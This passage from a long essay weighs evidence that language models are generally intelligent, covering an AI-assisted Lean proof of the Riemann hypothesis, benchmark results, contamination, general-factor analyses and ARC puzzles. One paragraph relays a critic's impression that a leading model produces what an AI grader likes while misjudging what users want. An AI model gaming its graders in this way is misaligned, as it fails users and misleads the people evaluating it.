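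Critics agreed with that admission. The researchers had no fixed protocol, so readers cannot tell how many prompts they tried or which answers they left out. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, so Gary Marcus objected that nobody could know which tasks were new to the model. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI changed GPT-4 before releasing it. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, of Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

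These criticisms do not account for the horn, which is hard to attribute to memory. But one successful edit shows only that GPT-4 could sometimes connect code with a picture. The arithmetic result, though a failure, is better evidence because the researchers fixed the type of problem and counted the answers.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because anyone can check it without access to the model. The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

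The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual formula for estimating that number is only about 38,000 too high. Riemann found that the size of such errors depends on the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which he extended to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at certain points, called nontrivial zeros, and all of these have a real part between 0 and 1. If none has a real part above σ, then the error in counting the primes below x is at most about x^σ, apart from smaller factors. Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. For a trillion, this limits the error to roughly a million.

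On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, but no paper.

### What Lean certifies

The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the proof is valid, whether a person or a language model wrote it and however messy the code is. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in a post that Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes.

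A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead. The file may contain a placeholder for a missing step, an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or a familiar word defined in an unfamiliar way. If the file defined a prime as any odd number, for example, Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime.

The risk of proving the wrong statement was small here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before anyone had a proof, and Alpöge used that statement. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that people who read the definitions by hand found that they match what Riemann meant. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the library's version exactly.

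Others looked for remaining faults. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran similar tests. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted by Mint (2026). Two of the kernels they used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

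On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein also checked this version. After five hours, six kernels had accepted it, and a comparison confirmed that it proves the same statements. A mistake is now very unlikely, because several independently written programs and the people who read the definitions would all have had to miss it. The proof is therefore much better supported than anything in the "Sparks" paper.

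### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Lean can check a proof but not an account of how someone found it. The main source on the discovery is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov had proved a similar theorem in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, he constructed a polynomial of degree D with a zero of multiplicity m at every solution, so that each solution counts as m zeros. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted in this way, so

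N ≤ D/m

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, for instance, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives. This had kept Stepanov's method from working on the original hypothesis.

According to the note, Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided the work towards the corresponding situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to replace multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which transform one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested using √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X. Each additional link tightens the limit on the error by the same amount, but the difficulty of controlling the chain grows with the square of its length, and the two balance at about √X links. Alpöge says there were tens of contributions like this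 and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He is credible about the limits of his own understanding. Hindustan Times reports a footnote in which he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". But he works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof in the week of the company's stock-market debut, though he denies that the timing was deliberate. An outside observer's account of the whole process would be better evidence of who did what than his recollection.

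An earlier attempt suggests that his guidance mattered. In August Anthropic reported that its staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a related result, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. However, guidance may not fully explain the success in November, because the model may have improved in the meantime. Recent work may also have helped, since Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of a result connected with Stepanov's method. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together when they have recent work to build on, but it does not show that Claude could have chosen the approach by itself.

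### What mathematicians still do not understand

No one has yet explained the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Early reports mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said the figure was a joke. The most detailed guide is a 265-page draft that Rubinstein wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Readers can follow the outline of the argument, but they still have to trust Lean for the hardest parts.

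Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His preliminary impression is that Alpöge's proof draws on the full power of modern work in two large fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. This sounds more like new connections than a new type of mathematics. But until people understand the argument, they cannot tell how many original ideas it has or how much of it patiently assembles known theorems, which matters for the claim that these models have general intelligence.

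Claude can't have recalled the proof as a whole, because nobody had published one. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working for months without AI on a manuscript that now runs to about 900 pages, and he had shown it to colleagues. Even if some of it reached Claude, Masullo's approach is different, and he says his proof is far from ready. Claude must have drawn on thousands of published results, as any number theorist would, and combined them in a way that no one had before. This rules out the crudest version of the "stochastic parrot" view, that a model must fail when a problem is truly new.

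The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven prize problems. It normally requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize and that no journal had published a complete account. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

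### OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI had claimed to have solved another of the seven problems two months earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down, and supplied a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times, the result concerns the forced version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force.

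Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then compared the paper with the code, and reported in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says that Hansen still expects the code to contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If the code does contain a valid proof, the theorem is true, but the written argument remains unverified, and a mathematician who studies it to learn why the theorem is true could be studying a flawed proof.

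Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been using language models on closely related fluid equations, and published their results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and wrote that the first model-generated proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), that proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, so it was much less secure than the Riemann proof announced the same day.

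On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of results from an unreleased model, which The Next Web put at 722 manuscripts. The quality of the evidence varies. One 199-page paper shows that neither ζ nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with a real part above 7/8. This would limit the error in estimating the number of primes below a trillion to about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number itself, but mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists the accompanying Lean proof as written by an AI agent and reviewed by nobody. The release also includes a human-edited companion paper with the weaker bound of 11/12.

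*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples of other mathematicians checking or extending parts of the collection. Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of the 11/12 bound for ζ. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam, working independently of each other, extended a result about the speed of matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to other number systems. Such work is a good sign that the results are sound and useful, but it covers a small part of the release. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a formal proof may contain errors.

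Later in October, OpenAI said its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations, but it did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then the claim deserves little weight.

### Failures and easy targets

Readers can't judge the model's success rate from the total of 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems it attempted. A model that solves only 1% of open problems will produce ten proofs if it tries a thousand, and a reader who sees only those ten may think it can solve almost anything.

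Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted the failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They gave a system built on Gemini 700 problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all marked as open. The system judged most of its own attempts to be failures and kept 212 possible solutions. Experts could grade 200 of them:

| Result | Solutions |
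|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 13 correct solutions, eight were already in the literature, and only five seemed to be new. Described one by one, those five would have made impressive case reports. Current models would surely do better than this system, which dates from December 2025, but the study shows how much a list of successes can leave out. It also shows why a model might really be recalling a published solution when it solves an obscure problem. That isn't a real possibility for the Riemann hypothesis, because a solution could hardly have gone unnoticed.

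Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis also differs from the problems solved earlier because people had named it in advance, over decades, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. The earlier problems, he argues, might have been famous ones that happened to be easy for models. He is right that luck in the choice of target is a poor explanation for the Riemann proof. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had not expected a proof until about 2035, so few of them can have thought the problem easy. Naming the target in advance still does not give a success rate, and Claude's failure in August shows that even this problem took more than one attempt.

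Proving a hard theorem is also weak evidence that a model can do other kinds of work. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible partly because Lean automatically rejects bad arguments, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and keep only what passes. Mistakes in a wedding plan may not be discovered until the day of the wedding.

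## Standard tests of ability

Standard tests count a model's failures, which case reports usually leave out. Every model gets the same questions and is scored by the same rule. The score measures performance only on those questions. Whether it indicates other abilities depends on how well the questions represent those abilities and on whether the developer trained the model with the test in mind.

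### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first tried a simpler version with one conversation partner at a time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time after five minutes of conversation, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

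The 2025 study followed Turing's original design. Interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and a model at once, then chose which was the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and others recruited online. Some models received a persona prompt, which told them to play a particular human character with a particular style. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine:

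| System | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, interrogators correctly identified the person less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Models also passed in a replication with 15-minute conversations. Students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus.

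Bergen thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, not by being intelligent, and he says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models did worse without a persona, which suggested to him that they can appear human but may not be able to work out what that takes. ELIZA's result supports his reading. ELIZA follows only simple rules, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and answer questions on almost any subject.

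### How quickly hard tests wore out

Exams with right answers avoid this problem, but models have improved so fast that the leading ones soon all score close to the maximum, and the exams no longer distinguish between them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists MMLU-Pro, the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) as legacy tests.

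Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, was meant to stay difficult for longer. Around 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The first scores were therefore bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o1, the best model at launch, scored about 8%.

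This method of selection slightly exaggerates later progress. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, it will probably fail when the question is checked, and the question goes into the exam. The same model may then get it right at the next attempt without having improved. But such luck cannot explain the later scores. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4% by February 2026, a little later than the organisers had thought plausible. AGI Society lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, though with tools. Live Science puts human experts at around 90%, presumably on questions in their own fields, since nobody is an expert in 100 subjects. Artificial Analysis has already replaced the exam with a version called HLE-Diamond, although models can still improve on the original.

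FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of 43 problems. It later solved the remaining one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Because each test covers only a short stretch of progress, Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model with capability C will score about

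σ(α (C − D))

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and α determines how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all these numbers together. Models that have taken both old and new tests link the two, so GPT-4 and Astra can appear on the same scale even if they share few tests.

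On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. These gains are good evidence for the path claim, at least if RL and the other additions of those years count as modest, but not for the arrival claim, because no point on the scale marks human ability. The size of a point is also arbitrary, so only the individual tests can show how much more a model at 167 can do than one at 150.

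Artificial Analysis runs a similar index with more recent results. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models were tied at 62 on it, excluding the most expensive setting of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But he thought GPT-6.2 Astra was strikingly bad at working out what a user wanted, though very good at producing what an AI grader would like. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are a reason to doubt that models with the same score are equally capable in practice.

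### A general factor among language models

A single index makes sense only if scores on different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He attributed this to a single factor, g, or general intelligence.

The usual way to measure the strength of such a factor is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is called the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, it accounts for a share of

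(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

With five tests, the first principal component accounts for 60% of the variance in scores if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if the tests are uncorrelated. In people, the share is typically 40 to 60%. Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this statistical regularity. Spearman thought of g, the general factor, as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern arises if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests happen to share some of them.

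In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined whether a single general factor could explain much of the variation in language models' test scores. Across 591 models and 12 tests, one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the models showed general achievement rather than general intelligence, because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems.

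Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor had changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 tests, although 58% of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Among these, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the tests:

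| Period | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks that laboratories were at first scaling up the same method, which improved every ability at once, and that reasoning models such as o1 then made the abilities less closely correlated. The idea is plausible, but the fall to 64% depends on four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm it. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90%. Tests that have become too easy could also produce a fall. If the newest models all score between 90% and 97% on a test, the small remaining differences are partly chance, and chance differences on one test do not predict those on another.

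He also removed the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between tests then became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative remainders on others. For five tests with similar leftover variation, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

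A strong common factor is weaker evidence of general intelligence in models than it might seem. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. Similarly, developers build each new model to improve on the last, so old models tend to do badly on all the tests and new ones tend to do well. Even if a model learned history and programming by separate mechanisms, more parameters and more text would improve its performance in both subjects. Models also learn from much the same web pages, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known tests.

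Krakauer tried to correct for model age by subtracting the average improvement over time. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain only part of it. But models released in the same month can still differ in size, which the correction doesn't account for. A better experiment would compare models with equal compute and deliberately different training data. If a model trained on much more law and much less mathematics still kept its rank in both subjects, a shared mechanism would be a more likely explanation.

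### Scores on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from decades of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

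| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained were for vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. Neither model could store long-term memories. In one memory task, the system has to name a person it met yesterday, and in another it has to apply a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this weakness by giving models very long context windows, which are expensive to run and would not hold weeks of experience.

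GPT-5's total of 57, which makes it look more than halfway to AGI, depends on weighting the ten scores equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that adding the scores lets a strong ability make up for a missing one, as when a system earns 9 points for speed and none for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

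*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one very low score pulls down the whole result. GPT-5's four scores for working memory, as percentages, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 44, and the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero because one of the scores is zero. Replacing that score with 0.0001 gives the published value, while replacing it with 1 would give 19. The method prevents a system from making up for a missing ability, but when a score is zero, the result depends mostly on the arbitrary small number used to replace it.

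The score also depends on which abilities are tested. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16. These include touch and bodily movement, so a system could score 100 without being able to make coffee. Grading also takes some judgment, because the framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions.

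In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and nobody appears to have published a score for Astra. Astra would surely do better than GPT-5 on reasoning about new problems. Its score for storing memories is harder to guess because it would depend on whether the graders accepted notes kept by the surrounding software.

### Contamination and faulty questions

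A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the questions or close variants of them. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones and see whether the score falls. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by having people write more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Exposure to the test questions had therefore raised some scores, but it did not account for most of the models' ability on these problems.

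SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in open-source software. A program checks each fix by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

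The two faults make each other worse. A test program that accepts only repairs resembling the original will fail a model that writes a different but correct repair and pass one that remembers the original. Further gains in high scores may then reflect better memory.

FrontierMath also had faulty questions. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, Epoch AI issued a corrected version that reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from somewhat different tests, but the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest. Contamination is harder to rule out, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch AI keeps some back as a check.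 The mathematical proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 make it more plausible that models can solve such problems without having seen them.

### Tests designed for people

Exams for people leave out what nearly everyone can do, because a question that every candidate gets right does not help rank them. Law exams do not check whether a candidate can count the cups on a table or remember what happened yesterday. For the reason Melanie Mitchell gave, examiners can assume these abilities in a person but not in a language model.

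*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such abilities, written at Google. It has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. The best five answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

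Part of the fall is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, succeeds four times in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also looked for prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the prompts are not a fair sample of everyday tasks. The results give some support to Toby Walsh's prediction that people would keep finding trivial things that models get wrong. However, the best five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they seem to lack reliability more than ability. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that leading models had improved significantly on the test in the previous six months.

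Average scores on both kinds of exam can hide which tasks a model fails. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. The paper suggests arranging tasks by difficulty and counting a model as more general if it succeeds up to a certain level and then fails than if its successes are scattered. On this measure, a weak model that can do only the easiest tasks, but all of them, is more general than one that proves theorems and miscounts mugs. That fits Agüera y Arcas's distinction between generality and performance, but few people would say the weaker model is closer to AGI.

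Dhar and colleagues also reject the idea that any fixed set of tasks can stand for intelligence. They would define a model's generality as its expected score over a whole range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f is the model's score on a task, and Q determines how often each kind of task comes up. If evaluators agreed on Q, they could get a good estimate of the model's average score from a few hundred tasks drawn at random, and could draw new ones whenever developers had trained on the old. But someone has to choose Q, and the choice affects the score. Astra would score very differently on tasks from an accountant's working day than on tasks from a nurse's.

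## Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles and games

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can prepare a machine for any task they know about. He designed a test in which every problem is supposed to be new to whoever takes it. Language models at first scored close to zero on all three versions but have since mastered them, the latest in about six months. The results are relevant mainly to the core claim, since a system that can only repeat what it has seen should fail the test.

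### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability that would have worked for many other things. A program's skill may come from rules that a programmer wrote or from millions of practice games, neither of which helps it with anything else. Chollet concludes that researchers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In his view, people who see intelligence in the finished program are confusing the program's intelligence with that of the researchers who built it.

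He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Apart from some weights, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about a task, and experience is what it learns from practising the task. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much of the solution goes beyond that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed a hundred games counts as more intelligent than the one that needed a million. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate them exactly.

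*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This weaker view is enough to make the test worthwhile, and it is easier to defend, since an experienced doctor who learns slowly is not obviously less intelligent than a student who learns quickly.

### Solving an ARC puzzle

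Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. In this invented puzzle, every grid has a black background:

| Grid | Shapes in the input | Shapes in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red (5 cells), blue (3 cells), green (2 cells) | Red |
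| Example 2 | Red (4 cells), yellow (6 cells) | Yellow |
| Example 3 | Two green (3 cells each), blue (5 cells) | Blue |
| Test | Two orange (4 cells each), grey (6 cells) | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape or to keep the largest one. The second example rules out red. The third rules out keeping whichever colour covers the most cells, because green covers six cells and blue, which is kept, covers only five. The rule is therefore to keep the largest single shape. The answer to the test is the grey shape alone, in its original position, and every cell has to be right.

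The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. They do not require language or schooling. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one would not help with the next.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. The language model GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored about 5% four years later, so the scaling that had raised scores on most other tests had almost no effect on this one.

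In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2,000 per puzzle. Solim LeGris and colleagues had found that ordinary people solved an average of 64% of a similar set of puzzles.

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the test, claims that no other benchmark pinpointed the moment when AI moved "beyond pure memorization". The jump was striking, but the claim understates what earlier models could do, since GPT-3 could already learn to unscramble words from examples in its prompt. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. o3 still had to work out the different rules of the hidden puzzles, but it had already seen their format in training.

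ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people to make sure that humans could solve every puzzle, though the average participant solved only about 60%. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives launch scores of 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the end of the year, scores were much higher, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) for the competition entry and ARC Prize for the two later systems:

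| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025 | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, and later models passed 90%. Cost also matters, because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the test, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

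It is unclear how much of this progress came from a better ability to handle new problems. Models receive the grids as arrays of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt had not named the test or explained the colours. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training.

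*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents similar puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions, by accident or on purpose. This would be another way of gaining skill through extensive practice. But the colour code proves only that the model had been exposed to such puzzles, and nobody has measured how much that exposure raised the scores.

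There is also evidence that a system can do fairly well on ARC without being general. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for short rules to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is higher than the launch score of Claude 3.7, which could write essays and software.

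This supports the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A high score is stronger evidence of general intelligence when the same model also does well on unrelated tasks, as the leading language models do.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, but no instructions on what these do or how to win. They have to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Nothing changes until they act, so quick reactions don't help.

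The deep-sea diver with her two unlabelled buttons faced a simpler form of this problem, and random play is nearly useless in both cases. The designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy first levels. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110, which are harder and work differently, for testing.

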